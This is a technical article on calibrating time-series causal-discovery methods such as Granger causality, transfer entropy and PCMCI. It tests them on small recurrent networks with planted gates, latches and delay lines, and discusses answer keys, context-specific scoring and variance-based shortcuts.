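# Testing Methods for Inferring Lagged Influence on Recurrent Networks with Known Context-Dependent Routing

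## Inferring which units influence which when connections can switch

Causal discovery from time series uses recordings of several quantities over time to infer which of them influence which others, and after what delay. Climate scientists use it on systems they cannot experiment on, and neuroscientists use it on recordings of neurons. The same methods apply to artificial neural networks, and anyone running such a network can record all of its internal activity. Most of these methods infer a single fixed set of influences, but in many networks the influences change because a part of the network called a gate lets an influence through under one condition and blocks it under another. Researchers can check what a method recovers against the right answer by testing it on small networks whose gates they have built in or otherwise know beforehand.

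### Recurrent networks and lag

A recurrent neural network is a set of units, each holding a number, that update together in discrete time steps. A unit's next value depends on the present values of the units that feed into it, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. *CORNN* (2023), a paper on fitting such networks quickly to neural recordings, uses a common form of the update. With the time index moved along by one it reads

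r(t+1) = (1 − α) r(t) + α tanh[W r(t) + U u(t+1)]

Here r(t) is the list of unit values at step t, u is the external input, W holds the weights between units, and U holds the weights from the input. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and α sets how fast old values fade. Recording r at each of T steps gives the activation time series, a table with T rows and one column per unit. A method that infers influence from activity uses only this table.

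A lagged influence is an effect of one unit's value at one time step on another unit's value a stated number of steps later. That number is the lag. The entry of W in row i and column j sets how strongly unit j's value at one step affects unit i's value at the next, so its lag is 1. Longer lags appear when a signal passes through unrecorded units or when the network contains a delay. *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, distinguishes a window graph, which keeps the lag of every link, from a summary graph, which records only that one series influences another. According to the survey, most work aims for the summary graph.

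### Measuring influence from activity alone

The oldest of the measures is Granger causality. As Ding, Chen and Bressler recount in *Granger Causality*, Wiener proposed that one series influences another if knowing the first improves the prediction of the second, and Granger later turned the idea into a comparison of regressions. To test whether x influences y while allowing for other recorded series z, one fits two models:

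- y(t) from the past of y and the past of z, leaving an error e
- y(t) from the past of y, the past of z and the past of x, leaving an error e′

Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, give the standard measure as F = ln[var(e) / var(e′)], the logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances. F is zero when the past of x adds nothing to the prediction. The series z matter because comparing x and y alone can mislead. Ding and colleagues describe one process driving two others with different delays. If only those two are analysed, the one that receives the signal earlier appears to influence the one that receives it later.

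A small system from *InfantConnect* (2026), a paper on analysing infant brain recordings, illustrates the calculation. The system is x(t) = 0.5 x(t−1) + noise and y(t) = 0.4 y(t−1) + 0.8 x(t−1) + noise, where both noise terms have variance 1. Each regression uses one past time step. Predicting y from its own past leaves an error variance of about 1.75. Adding the past value of x reduces this to 1, so F is ln 1.75, or about 0.56. Adding the past value of y does not improve the prediction of x, so F is zero in that direction.

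Transfer entropy puts uncertainty in the place of prediction error. Schreiber (2008), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, defined it through the change in the probabilities of a target's next value once the source's past is available too. In the simplest case, which the review *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) writes out, it is a conditional mutual information:

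T = I( y(t+1) ; x(t) | y(t) ) = H( y(t+1) | y(t) ) − H( y(t+1) | y(t), x(t) )

H stands for entropy, the average uncertainty about a value, and the bar means "given". One of Schreiber's test systems shows why it matters to condition on the target's own past. The system is a chain of simple chaotic maps in which each site drives only the next. At one coupling strength, the whole chain settles into a pattern that repeats every two steps. One site's value then gives a full bit of information about its neighbour's next value, although the sites exchange nothing new. The transfer entropy is zero because the neighbour's own past already supplies that bit.

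For Gaussian variables, Granger causality (F) and transfer entropy (T) are equivalent. Barnett and colleagues proved that F = 2T when T is in natural-log units, so x and y in the example above have a transfer entropy of 0.28. For non-Gaussian variables, a nonzero F still implies a nonzero T, but F need not equal 2T. A gate in effect multiplies one signal by another, which generally makes the activity non-Gaussian, so the choice of measure could matter in gated networks. Transfer entropy is also harder to estimate. Barnett and colleagues knew of no general result for the sampling distribution of its estimates, whereas the large-sample distribution for Granger causality is standard.

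Both measures are zero when the source adds no information about the target, and a conditional-independence test checks for this directly. *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, Nowack and colleagues, 2017) defines a link from x to y at lag τ as dependence between x(t−τ) and y(t) given the rest of the recorded past, up to some maximum lag. The test can be linear, checking whether a partial correlation differs from zero, which is equivalent to a lag-specific version of Granger causality. It can also be nonlinear, for instance using a nearest-neighbour estimate of conditional mutual information.

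Conditioning on the whole past requires a lot of data, because a network of 100 units with lags up to 5 has 499 other past values to condition on for every candidate link. Runge and colleagues showed how this makes real links harder to detect, using 468 months of climate records in which Pacific sea temperatures influence air temperatures over British Columbia. With one unrelated series added, the test detected the link in 85% of trials. When the added series was driven by the Pacific temperatures, the rate fell to 53%, and adding six more irrelevant series lowered it to 40%. Their method, PCMCI, first narrows each variable's past to a short list of likely causes, then tests each link by conditioning only on the short lists for its source and target.

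### Why not read the weights?

Inferring connections from activity is useful even when a trained network's weights are known, because the weights alone do not show which paths are in use on a given input. In the update above, a small change in unit j reaches unit i multiplied by the weight and by the slope of tanh at unit i's summed input. That slope is 1 at an input of 0 and about 0.01 at an input of 3, so the same weight can transmit a signal about a hundred times more strongly in one state than in another. *Revealing networks from dynamics* (2014), an introduction to network inference, notes that one physical network may display different effective connections in different states. *Statistical Perspective on Functional and Causal Neural Connectomics* (Biswas and Shlizerman, 2021) makes a similar point about brains, where a single wiring diagram is compatible with several behaviours.

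Intervention is the other alternative, and in principle the better one. Barnett and colleagues concede that only perturbing a system and observing the consequences identifies physical causes unambiguously. *Mechanistic?* (2024), a paper on the language of interpretability research, points out that artificial networks permit this where brains mostly do not. However, intervention can require many runs. In a network of 1,000 units, perturbing each unit once and reading all the others takes 1,000 runs from each starting state, and those runs miss any influence whose gate is closed in that state. Finding such an influence requires either trying more starting states or perturbing two units together, a candidate gate and a candidate source, and there are 499,500 pairs. Recordings of ordinary activity take very little computation by comparison and could at least narrow the list of pairs worth trying.

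None of this applies to a network of four units, where anyone can quickly run every intervention. The reason to use inference methods on such a network is to calibrate them against its known wiring.

### The two-source switch

The smallest useful test case has one target y, two sources a and b, and a context c, the variable whose value sets which gate is open:

y(t+1) = c(t) a(t) + (1 − c(t)) b(t) + ε(t+1)

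At every step, a and b take new, independent values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The context c is 1 or 0 with equal probability, independently of everything else, and ε is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 0.25. The target copies a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. A few ordinary network units can carry out the same rule. In both contexts the target's variance is 1.25, of which 1 comes from the source being copied. The context and the copied source together therefore explain 80% of the variance, and the other source explains none of it at that step.

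Each context has its own graph, called a context-specific graph. When c is 1, the graph has a single arrow from a to y at lag 1, and when c is 0, it has a single arrow from b to y. The union graph contains every arrow that appears in at least one context-specific graph.

Suppose we want one graph for all time steps, with a fixed weight on each arrow. The first context requires a weight of 1 on a and 0 on b, and the second requires the reverse. A linear regression over all the data averages the two, which gives a graph that is wrong at every step, since raising a by one unit raises y by one unit or not at all, never by half a unit. Adding an arrow from c does not fix this. Switching c from 0 to 1 changes y by a − b, which is positive as often as negative and averages to zero, so no fixed weight on c is correct. The value of c determines whether a or b influences y, which a sum of separately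 weighted sources cannot express.

An unweighted graph with arrows from a, b and c is still correct as a list of what matters, and together with the formula it describes the switch completely. Gong and colleagues' window graph assumes that the causal structure is the same at all times. PCMCI requires at least that links neither appear nor vanish during the recording, according to Saggioro, de Wiljes and colleagues (2020) in *Reconstructing regime-dependent causal relationships from observational time series*. If c is among the recorded series, the switch meets this requirement, because the rule that turns a, b and c into y never changes, though the linear model still fails. If c was not recorded, the link from a comes and goes with no outward sign. Saggioro and colleagues treat such an unknown background condition as a form of hidden common cause. For example, El Niño influences rainfall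 over India in summer but, climate scientists generally assume, only marginally in winter. The calendar indicates the context in that case, but in a network the context may be a unit that nobody has identified.

This raises two questions. The first is which methods recover both context-specific graphs and the variable that selects between them, rather than just the union graph, which is much easier to recover. The second is whether a method's success on a network of a few units is a reason to trust it on a large model, where nobody knows the correct answer.

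### The missing benchmark

The direct way to settle the first question would be to run several causal-discovery methods on the same set of recurrent networks with planted gates and score each method separately in each context. Repeated searches of the preprint server arXiv found no such study, though they may have missed a journal or conference paper published elsewhere. Claims about how a method behaves on gated networks therefore rely heavily on the method's assumptions and on arithmetic with examples like the switch.

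Biswas and Shlizerman come closest. They simulated four neurons in which the first two drive the third and the third drives the fourth, using linear equations, then nonlinear ones, then a continuous-time recurrent network. They ran 25 simulations of each and applied Granger causality and two versions of the PC algorithm, a general method that builds a graph from conditional-independence tests. Granger causality found 16.7% of the true links in the recurrent network, and the PC versions found 28% and 33.2%. The highest possible score was 43%, because four of the seven true links run from a neuron to itself and the methods as applied do not report such links.

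Their linear case is odder. Granger causality found only one of the three links, but the simulation's equations imply that the first neuron's past cuts the error variance for the third from 6 to 2, an F of 1.10, and that the second neuron's past gives an F of 0.18. With 10,000 time steps, chance alone would produce an F of around 0.0001 per lag, so any ordinary significance test should detect both links. The misses probably come from the cut-off or the software settings, so the ranking of methods deserves little trust. In any case, all the weights in these simulations are fixed and nothing is gated.

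A method that predicts activity well may still fail to recover the connections behind it. *SynapsNet* (2024), a paper on modelling populations of neurons, also tested methods on known wiring, comparing three over 50 synthetic runs. One of them, a recurrent model named CURBD, explained 93% of the variance in activity but failed to recover the connections. The paper's own method predicted activity much less well but recovered the connections with over 80% accuracy.

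Some tests of causal discovery include links that switch, but most of these use abstract time series in which the experimenter imposes the switching from outside. For example, *Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families* (2026) draws a separate random graph for each hidden regime, and *Mask2Cause* (2026) adds a link that is active only in the second half of the series. In a network, the context can instead be a unit that switches the links and is itself influenced by the other units.

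Studies that do start from a suitable network have tested something else. *CORNN* trained a network to hold three bits in memory, which is close to what a gated test case needs, and tested how well a fitting procedure copies the network. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) scored fitted models against a simulated zebrafish circuit by comparing Jacobians, the tables of how strongly each unit's next value responds to each unit's present value. It set the outside inputs to zero and averaged over 11 states of the network, which combines a link's open and closed states into a single number.

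## What counts as a true influence, and how to score its recovery

To score a method, the experimenter needs an answer key that lists the influences a network really has. A planted network makes this possible, because the experimenter knows its influences and gates before applying any method. The zebrafish comparison used averaged Jacobians as its key, but there are other options. The experimenter could count an influence of a source unit on a target unit if

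- the weight from the source to the target is not zero
- the Jacobian entry for the pair is not zero at the network's current state, so a tiny change in the source would change the target at the next step
- setting the source to a stated value, in a stated context, changes the target a stated number of steps later
- changing the source changes the network's output on its task

In a linear network, the weights, the Jacobian and interventions all give the same list of links at lag 1. In a gated network they can give different lists, so a method's score may depend on which list the experimenter chose as the ground truth.

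### How gates separate the definitions

The two-source switch, y(t+1) = c(t) a(t) + (1 − c(t)) b(t) + ε(t+1), has three derivatives:

∂y/∂a = c  ∂y/∂b = 1 − c  ∂y/∂c = a − b

When c is 1, the entry for a is 1 and the entry for b is 0. When c is 0, these values swap. So the Jacobian entries for a and b match the graph for each step's context. The entry for c, however, depends on the values of a and b. If they are equal, copying either gives the same result, and the context has no local influence. Exact ties essentially never happen with normally distributed sources, but a and b are within 0.1 of each other at about 5.6% of steps. Anyone who looked at the Jacobian only at such a step would conclude that c hardly matters.

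Averaging over many steps does not fix this, because a − b averages to zero even though its absolute value averages about 1.13. An experimenter who averages Jacobians should therefore average the absolute values of the entries, separately for each context.

The weights have the opposite problem, because they include links that have almost no effect. If another unit pushes a tanh unit's summed input (its pre-activation) from 0 down to −4, a source with a weight of 1 keeps that weight, but the unit's sensitivity to it falls from 1 to about 0.0013. A strict reading of the Jacobian definition still counts the link, because the sensitivity is not zero. However, with a source of variance 1 and the noise level of the switch, a linear regression would need about 1.1 million time steps to have an 80% chance of detecting a coefficient that small at the 5% level. A usable key therefore needs a minimum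 size below which a link counts as absent.

With a ReLU gate, the Jacobian and interventions can lead to opposite conclusions. A ReLU unit outputs its summed input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so a strong negative input closes it. If the closed gate outputs max(0, a − 4) for an input signal a, the derivative is zero whenever a is below 4, yet setting a to 5 produces an output of 1. If a has a standard normal distribution, it exceeds 4 about three times in 100,000 steps, so a recording with 10,000 closed-gate steps would probably contain no step with a above 4.

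The answer depends on the size of the perturbation. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (Balduzzi and Ghifary, 2015) proves that the slope of a line fitted to a function's responses to random input perturbations approaches the derivative as the perturbations shrink. For the closed gate at a = 0, perturbations with a standard deviation of 1 give a slope of about 0.00003, and those with a standard deviation of 4 give a slope of 0.16. The Jacobian therefore describes very small interventions, and an experimenter who cares about larger ones has to state how large.

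Defining influence by its effect on task output is useful for finding out which influences matter to behaviour. It is a poor answer key for a method that sees only unit activity, because it would penalize the method for finding links that exist. For example, if the network's task is to report whether y is positive, raising a by 0.1 when c is 1 always raises y by 0.1, but it changes the report at only about 3.6% of steps. The definition also misses a unit's influence when a second unit takes over whenever the first one fails, because removing the first does not change the output.

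For most tests, the best answer key is the effect of an intervention whose size and context the experimenter states. *Composable Causality* (Ferdous and Gani, 2026) describes a library for generating test data that stores every random draw, then reruns the system with one value changed and the same draws. Because the noise is identical in both runs, the difference between them is the exact effect. In the switch, changing a from 0.5 to 2 raises y by exactly 1.5 when c is 1 and leaves it unchanged when c is 0. At lag 1 the effect is always direct, because a signal takes at least one step to cross each connection. At longer lags the effect may have passed through a third unit, so the experimenter has to hold the other units at their original values to isolate a direct link.

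Existing benchmarks often use a simpler answer key. *CausalDynamics* (Herdeanu, Buch and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 5,300 test graphs built from systems of differential equations, and it counts an influence wherever one variable appears in another's equation. In the Rössler oscillator, one of its examples, dz/dt = b + zx − cz, where b and c are constants. The key records x's influence on z as a constant 1. But the derivative of dz/dt with respect to x is z itself, so z gates x's influence, which vanishes when z is zero. At the textbook settings, z stays close to zero for much of each cycle and then spikes. A method that reported x's influence only during the spikes would describe the system well, but it would get no credit for that under this key.

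### Union graphs, context-specific graphs and labels

Causal-discovery researchers call the effect of a closed gate context-specific independence, meaning that two variables are independent when a third has one value and dependent when it has another. Günther, Popescu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables*, write the basic case as Y = 1(R) g(X) + noise, where 1(R) is 1 in one context and 0 in the other. In the switch, y is independent of b when c is 1, but the union graph does not show this.

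*Labeled Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2013) keeps the information by labelling each arrow with the values of the target's other inputs at which the dependence vanishes. In a version of the switch where a and b are also 0 or 1, the arrow from a is labelled "c = 0" and the arrow from b is labelled "c = 1". The arrow from c is labelled "a = b", which is the exception that appeared in the Jacobian. Labelled graphs treat every variable as a possible context for the others. According to *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems* (2024), they require categorical variables and are hard to read. They also probably use data inefficiently when only one context variable is of interest.

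Units in a recurrent network usually take continuous values, so one graph per context is the more practical choice. Even then, Günther and colleagues show that "the graph in this context" can mean two things. In one of their examples, Y = max(T, T₀) + noise, and T almost never exceeds the threshold T₀ in one context. This is essentially the closed ReLU gate. Their physical graph keeps the arrow from T to Y in that context, because the rule for Y does not change and T does exceed T₀ elsewhere in the data. Their descriptive graph drops the arrow, because the values T takes in that context do not affect Y. They conclude that neither graph is the single correct one.

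The descriptive graph seems the fairer answer key for a method that works only from recordings, because recordings from one context cannot reveal an influence that operates only at values the context never produces. The physical graph is better if people will use the results to predict interventions, which can push a unit outside its usual range. Every arrow in the descriptive graph is also in the physical graph, so an experimenter can score against both and see how much of the difference comes from links that never operated during the recording.

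Neither graph includes links that appear only because the analyst split the data by context. This matters when the context is endogenous, meaning influenced by the units under study. Suppose the context c is 1 whenever the previous value of a plus the present value of b is positive. Over the whole recording, a and b are independent, but within either context, a's previous value and b's present value have a correlation of about −0.47, which looks just like an influence at lag 1. The correlation is real, but changing a would not change b, so the link should count as false in the key.

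Keeping a separate graph for each context becomes impractical when there are many gates, because k links that switch on and off independently produce up to 2ᵏ contexts (Rabel and Runge, 2026, *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts*). Ten such links can require 1,024 graphs, which leaves about ten steps for each in a recording of 10,000 steps. Rabel and Runge instead treat every switching link as having its own local context and draw one union graph with the switching links marked. For the two-source switch, the marks alone would not show that exactly one of the two links is open at a time. Their method finds which combinations occur in a separate step. An answer key for a network with many gates can also use a single marked graph if it records the condition that opens each gated link.

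### Scoring by source, target, lag and context

Each entry in the key is then a yes or a no for one source, one target, one lag and one context. Ferdous and Gani already store the truth by source, target and lag, so a gated network only adds a fourth index. The usual summary score is

F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN))

where TP is the number of links the method reports correctly, FP the number it reports wrongly and FN the number it misses. A link reported at the wrong lag counts as both a false link and a missed one.

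An analyst can easily get the context index wrong by one step. In the switch, c(t) determines which source reaches y(t+1), so the link from a(t) to y(t+1) belongs under c(t). Because c takes a new independent value at every step, grouping the data by c(t+1) instead produces two data sets that each mix the contexts evenly, and any method will return the pooled result for both. If the context changed only every 50 steps, the same mistake would put just 2% of the data in the wrong group.

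An F1 over all links can hide a complete failure on the gates. Take two contexts with one gated link open in each, and a method that ignores the context and reports the union graph both times. It gets two entries right and wrongly reports two closed links, for an F1 of 0.67. Now add eight links that are open in both contexts. The same method gets 18 entries right and 2 wrong, and its F1 rises to 0.95, although it has found out nothing more about the gates. Some other poor answers do nearly as well:

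| Answer given | F1, no other links | F1, eight permanent links | Gated links: hit rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct graph in each context | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Union graph in both contexts | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0 |
| No gated links at all | 0 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Gated links in the wrong contexts | 0 | 0.89 | −1 |

The remedy is to separately score gated links, which are open in some contexts and closed in others. F1 is not ideal even for these links, because the union graph's score depends on how often the gates are open. The union graph scores 0.95 if every gated link is open in nine contexts out of ten, but 0.18 if every gated link is open in one out of ten.

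The table's last column avoids this by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate. The hit rate is the share of open gated links that the method reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of closed gated links that it reports. A method that reports all the gated links in every context, or none of them, scores zero. Günther and colleagues reported both rates for the union graph and for the context-specific graphs, but not for the changing links alone. Since the difference does not measure recovery of the permanent links, it should accompany an ordinary F1 for the union graph.

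Small conventions can change these numbers. The context variable is constant within each context, so no test there can detect its influence. Günther and colleagues copy its arrows from the union graph into each context's graph. Doing this for the switch adds an arrow from c to y in both contexts and raises the union graph's F1 from 0.67 to 0.80.

The cut-off also matters, because most methods give each link a strength or a p-value, and someone has to choose the value at which a link counts as detected. Ferdous and Gani tuned their methods' settings against the true graph on a separate run of each system. They warn that the resulting scores are better than a user without the true graph could expect.

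Graph scores also ignore how strong an influence is. Brouillard, Squires and colleagues (2024), in *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data*, reviewed 167 papers from major machine-learning conferences. All the papers that used simulated data compared graphs, but only 9% of them tested how well a method predicts the effects of interventions. Brouillard and colleagues consider that test closest to what most users want. It is easy to run on a planted network. In the switch, a pooled linear fit always predicts that raising a by 1 raises y by 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25. Always predicting no effect gives an average squared error of 0.5, twice as high. A method that has found both contexts should have an error close to zero.

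### Shortcuts through variance

A method can also score well by exploiting an artifact of how the data were simulated. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) showed that variance tends to increase from causes to effects in commonly simulated systems. If B = wA + noise, the variance of B is w² times the variance of A, plus the variance of the noise. Variables further downstream accumulate variance from more ancestors. The paper defines varsortability as the share of directed paths that run from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. At 0.5, variance carries no information about the causal order, and at 1, sorting the variables by variance recovers a correct causal order.

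Reisach and colleagues simulated linear systems whose varsortability averaged above 0.94. Varsortability is the share of causal paths that end at a variable with higher variance than the one they start from. A baseline that sorts the variables by variance, then regresses each on the ones before it, did as well as several prominent methods. Those methods failed to recover the graph once Reisach and colleagues standardised the data by rescaling every variable to the same variance.

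The two-source switch has this flaw, because sorting its variables by variance puts the target y last. The variance is 0.25 for c, 1 for a and b, and 1.25 for y. But sorting by variance gives a method no advantage here, because the direction of influence is already known from the time order. The value of a at one step can influence y at the next, but a later value cannot influence an earlier one.

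Simulated time series suggest that this holds more generally. *Sortability of Time Series Data* (Lohse and Wahl, 2024) reports a varsortability of about 0.71 for links within a single time step, but only 0.54 to 0.56 for lagged links. The paper also tests DYNOTEARS, which fits both kinds of link at once by penalised regression. DYNOTEARS recovered same-step links better when varsortability was higher, while its F1 on lagged links seemed unaffected.

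Ferdous and Gani's benchmark contains both kinds of link, and the shortcut does matter there. On the raw data, DYNOTEARS had an F1 of 0.99 and the sorting baseline had 0.93. After standardisation they scored 0.82 and 0.81, barely above the 0.79 that the baseline's regression scored with the variables in random order. The scores of PCMCI with partial correlations and of a Granger F-test did not change, because neither method depends on scale.

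Variance ordering is therefore a minor worry for a network recorded at every update, but it matters again if the recording is coarser than the updates. If someone averages activity over blocks of ten steps, for example, most lag-1 influences begin and end within one block, so timing no longer shows their direction. Scale can also reveal which links exist, even when the order of events is known. Reisach and colleagues cite a climate-data competition in which the size of the regression coefficients helped show which links were real, so ordinary regression on the raw data beat the causal-discovery methods.

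Standardising every series is the usual precaution, but it is incomplete. Reisach and colleagues found that the same simulations leave a pattern in the covariances that a method could still exploit. Lohse and Wahl question whether researchers should discard scale at all. Varsortability was 0.07 in river-flow records from the Danube, where variance fell downstream, and 0.9 or higher in almost every data set from a laboratory apparatus with known causal structure. Scale seems to carry real causal information in such physical systems.

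The case for standardising is stronger in artificial networks, where scale can be arbitrary. In a ReLU network, multiplying everything a unit receives from elsewhere by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes the unit's variance 100 times larger but leaves the behaviour of the other units unchanged. The influences are the same, so if a method's graph changes after this edit, the method is responding to scale.

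In gated networks, variance can also leak the context. In the switch, a and b have equal variance, so the variance of y is 1.25 whichever source it copies. If a had a variance of 4 instead, the variance of y would be 4.25 when c is 1 and 1.25 when c is 0. The best guess of the context from a single value of y would then be right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If each context lasted for hundreds of steps, a method could detect context changes fairly clearly from the variance of y over a stretch of the recording, without identifying which source was responsible. Standardising the whole recording does not help, since it divides the values from both contexts by the same number. The experimenter has to give the sources matching distributions when building the network.

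## Hand-built networks with known switches

An experimenter who sets every weight in a network by hand knows its gates from the start. A few ReLU units can implement the two-source switch exactly, and small changes turn it into a memory, a variable delay or a gate that reverses an influence. Trained networks can also perform these tasks, but the experimenter has to find their gates before using them as test cases.

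### The two-source switch in ReLU units

Suppose the sources a and b always lie between 0 and some number M. Two gate units and a target then do the work:

g1(t+1) = ReLU(a(t) + M(c(t) − 1))

g2(t+1) = ReLU(b(t) − M c(t))

y(t+2) = g1(t+1) + g2(t+1) + ε(t+2)

When c is 1, the M terms in the first line cancel and g1 copies a, while g2 receives b − M, which is never positive, so it outputs 0. When c is 0, g1 receives a − M and outputs 0, while g2 copies b. The target adds the outputs of the two gate units one step later. The network uses only ordinary weights and biases. For example, the context reaches g1 with a weight of M, and g1 has a bias of −M.

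*Recurrent Orthogonal Networks and Long-Memory Tasks* (Henaff, Szlam and LeCun, 2016) uses the same gate with M = 1. The network has to add two marked numbers in a long series. Each number lies between 0 and 1 and comes with a marker, which is 1 for the two numbers to be added and 0 for the rest. A ReLU with weights of 1 on the number and the marker, and a bias of −1, outputs each marked number unchanged and outputs 0 for the others. A running total then sums these outputs.

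The gate works only if the sources stay in range, because a source above M leaks through when its gate is closed. The normally distributed sources in the original switch have no upper limit. Uniform sources between 0 and 3.46 are a good substitute, since they also have a variance of 1. The target's variance stays at 1.25 in both contexts, and a pooled linear fit still gives each source a weight of one half. An experimenter who wants normal sources can add 4 to each and set M to 8, which leaves about 6 values in 100,000 out of range.

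The gated link in the answer key depends on which units the experimenter records. If the recording includes g1, the gated link runs from a to g1 at lag 1, and the link from g1 to y has a fixed weight. If the recording omits g1 and g2, the gated link runs from a to y at lag 2.

If g1 is recorded, the physical and descriptive graphs also differ on the arrow from g1 to y. While c is 0, g1 stays at exactly 0, so the physical graph for that context includes the arrow but the descriptive graph does not.

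### A latch and its unlimited lags

A latch holds a value until the next write. It follows the rule

s(t+1) = g(t) u(t) + (1 − g(t)) s(t)

where u is the input and g is the write signal. This is the two-source switch with the target's own previous value as the second source. When g is 1 the latch takes the new input, and when g is 0 it keeps what it has. The one-bit version is the flip-flop of digital electronics. In *Exploring Flip Flop memories and beyond*, an input of 1 sets the stored value to 1, an input of −1 resets it to −1, and an input of 0 leaves it alone. Jarne and Laje (2019), in *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks as a function of network size*, use separate set and reset inputs and never send both at once.

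Feeding the output of the ReLU switch back in as source b does not quite give a latch. The signal would take two steps to go round the loop, so the network would hold one value on even steps and another on odd steps. Two units avoid the problem if the stored value is their sum, s = p + q:

p(t+1) = ReLU(u(t) + M(g(t) − 1))

q(t+1) = ReLU(p(t) + q(t) − M g(t))

A newly written value spends one step in p, then moves to q and stays there until the next write.

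If the experimenter records the latch, every influence in this network has a lag of 1. If the recording contains only the input, the write signal and an output that reads the latch at the same step with added noise, the lag from input to output is the time since the last write. With a write probability of 0.1 per step, the probability that the last write was k steps ago is 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹. A method with a maximum lag of 5 therefore covers 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of reads, and covering 95% requires a maximum lag of 29.

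That write rate comes from the benchmark in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023). Its strings consist of write, read and ignore instructions, each followed by a bit, and the bit after a read must match the one most recently written. In the standard version, 10% of instructions are writes and 80% are ignores. A sparse version has 1% writes and a dense one has 45%. The most recent write is within five instructions of the read for about 5% of reads in the sparse version and 95% in the dense one. Changing the write rate can therefore make the same latch nearly impossible or nearly trivial for a method with a fixed maximum lag.

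The unrecorded latch also breaks assumptions behind published guarantees. *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets* (2020) proves that PCMCI+, an extension of PCMCI to influences within a time step, finds the right links if the maximum lag is at least as long as the lag of any true cause. No maximum lag is long enough here, because the latch's inputs can act through it after any delay. *CITS* (2025), which presents a method for neural recordings, assumes that the next values depend only on a fixed number of recent steps (a finite Markov order). The recording violates this assumption because it omits the latch, although the latch and its inputs together satisfy it.

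This test requires noise on the output. Without it, the output would be a perfect copy of the latch, so leaving the latch out of the recording would hide no information.

### Copying after a fixed or a varying delay

A delay line is a row of units in which each copies the one before it:

d₁(t+1) = x(t), d₂(t+1) = d₁(t), and so on up to dₖ

The last unit always holds the input from k steps ago. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) describes a version that repeats its input indefinitely. At each step, every memory block passes its contents to the next, and the last block passes its contents back to the first.

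The delay line has no gate and its lag never changes, so a method that assumes fixed lags should recover the link from x to dₖ even if the experimenter records only those two. This makes the delay line a good positive control. A method that fails on it probably has too short a maximum lag, too little data or a bug, and its failures on gated networks would then not be evidence about gates.

Networks with different wiring can produce the same delay. Henaff and colleagues store symbols in pairs of units that rotate at different speeds and all return to their starting positions after a fixed number of steps. Until then, the pairs are out of step with one another and the symbol is unreadable. Other stored symbols interfere slightly. Henaff and colleagues estimate that with 10 symbols and 128 pairs, the squared interference is about 0.07, compared with 1 for the correct symbol. A test suite could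 include both networks, because input influences output in the same way in each, but the links between units are completely different. The wiring of trained networks can also vary without reducing accuracy. *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (2026) reports that deleting one group of recurrent couplings from a 72-unit copying network left its accuracy at 1.00.

In ordinary copying, the spacing between input and output is constant, so a model with fixed dynamics can solve the task by timing alone. Selective copying adds blanks at random positions, so the delay depends on the content of the input, and the model must keep or skip each symbol based on what it is. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) uses this contrast to motivate networks whose internal settings vary with the input.

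*Contextual Position Encoding* (2024) gives the example DBBCFBFBE, where B is the blank and the correct output is DCFFE. If the output starts as soon as the input ends, D reappears 9 steps after it arrived, C and the first F after 7, the second F after 6, and E after 5. Each non-blank symbol's lag is the length of the input minus the number of blanks before that symbol. Changing an early symbol to a blank therefore shortens the lag of every later non-blank symbol, even though those symbols are unchanged.

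A row of latches that share one write signal can do this task. The signal w is 1 when the current symbol is not blank:

r₁(t+1) = w(t) x(t) + (1 − w(t)) r₁(t)

rᵢ(t+1) = w(t) rᵢ₋₁(t) + (1 − w(t)) rᵢ(t)

The result is a delay line that advances only when a real symbol arrives. With five latches, the example ends with D in the last latch and E in the first. Holding w at 1 for the next few steps then reads the symbols out in order. Each latch is a pair of ReLU units, as above, so the five latches need ten units.

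Henaff and colleagues wrote that they knew of no explicit simple recurrent network of bounded size for a related task, in which the network must recall a stored sequence when signalled after a variable wait. The row of latches appears to provide one. An extra latch, set by the recall signal, can keep the row advancing once recall has begun. The number of units depends on how many symbols are stored rather than on the length of the wait.

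Most causal-discovery methods assume that the recording's statistics do not change over time, so they are awkward to test with separate input and output phases. The experimenter can instead run the row on an endless stream and read the last latch at every step. If half the symbols are blank, a symbol first reaches the fifth latch about 9 steps after it arrives on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8 steps. If 80% are blank, the average is 21 steps and the standard deviation is 8.9.

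The share of blanks should differ between test networks. *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (2024) defines the task with a fixed probability that each symbol is blank, which is the easiest way to generate data. But *MapFormer* (2025) warns that a model trained on one proportion of blanks can learn to look a fixed distance back instead of tracking the symbols. A causal-discovery method could likewise get partial credit by reporting the most common lag. *Contextual Position Encoding* guards against this by training on sequences with 256 blanks and also testing on sequences with 128 and 512.

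### A gate that reverses an influence

The gates so far either pass a signal or block it. A sign-flipping gate always passes the signal but sometimes reverses it:

y(t+1) = k(t) x(t) + ε(t+1), where k is 1 or −1

For x between −M and M, two ReLU units can do this exactly. One computes ReLU(x + Mk) and the other ReLU(−x − Mk). The target adds their outputs and subtracts M, which gives x when k is 1 and −x when k is −1. As with the switch, the extra layer raises the lag from 1 to 2.

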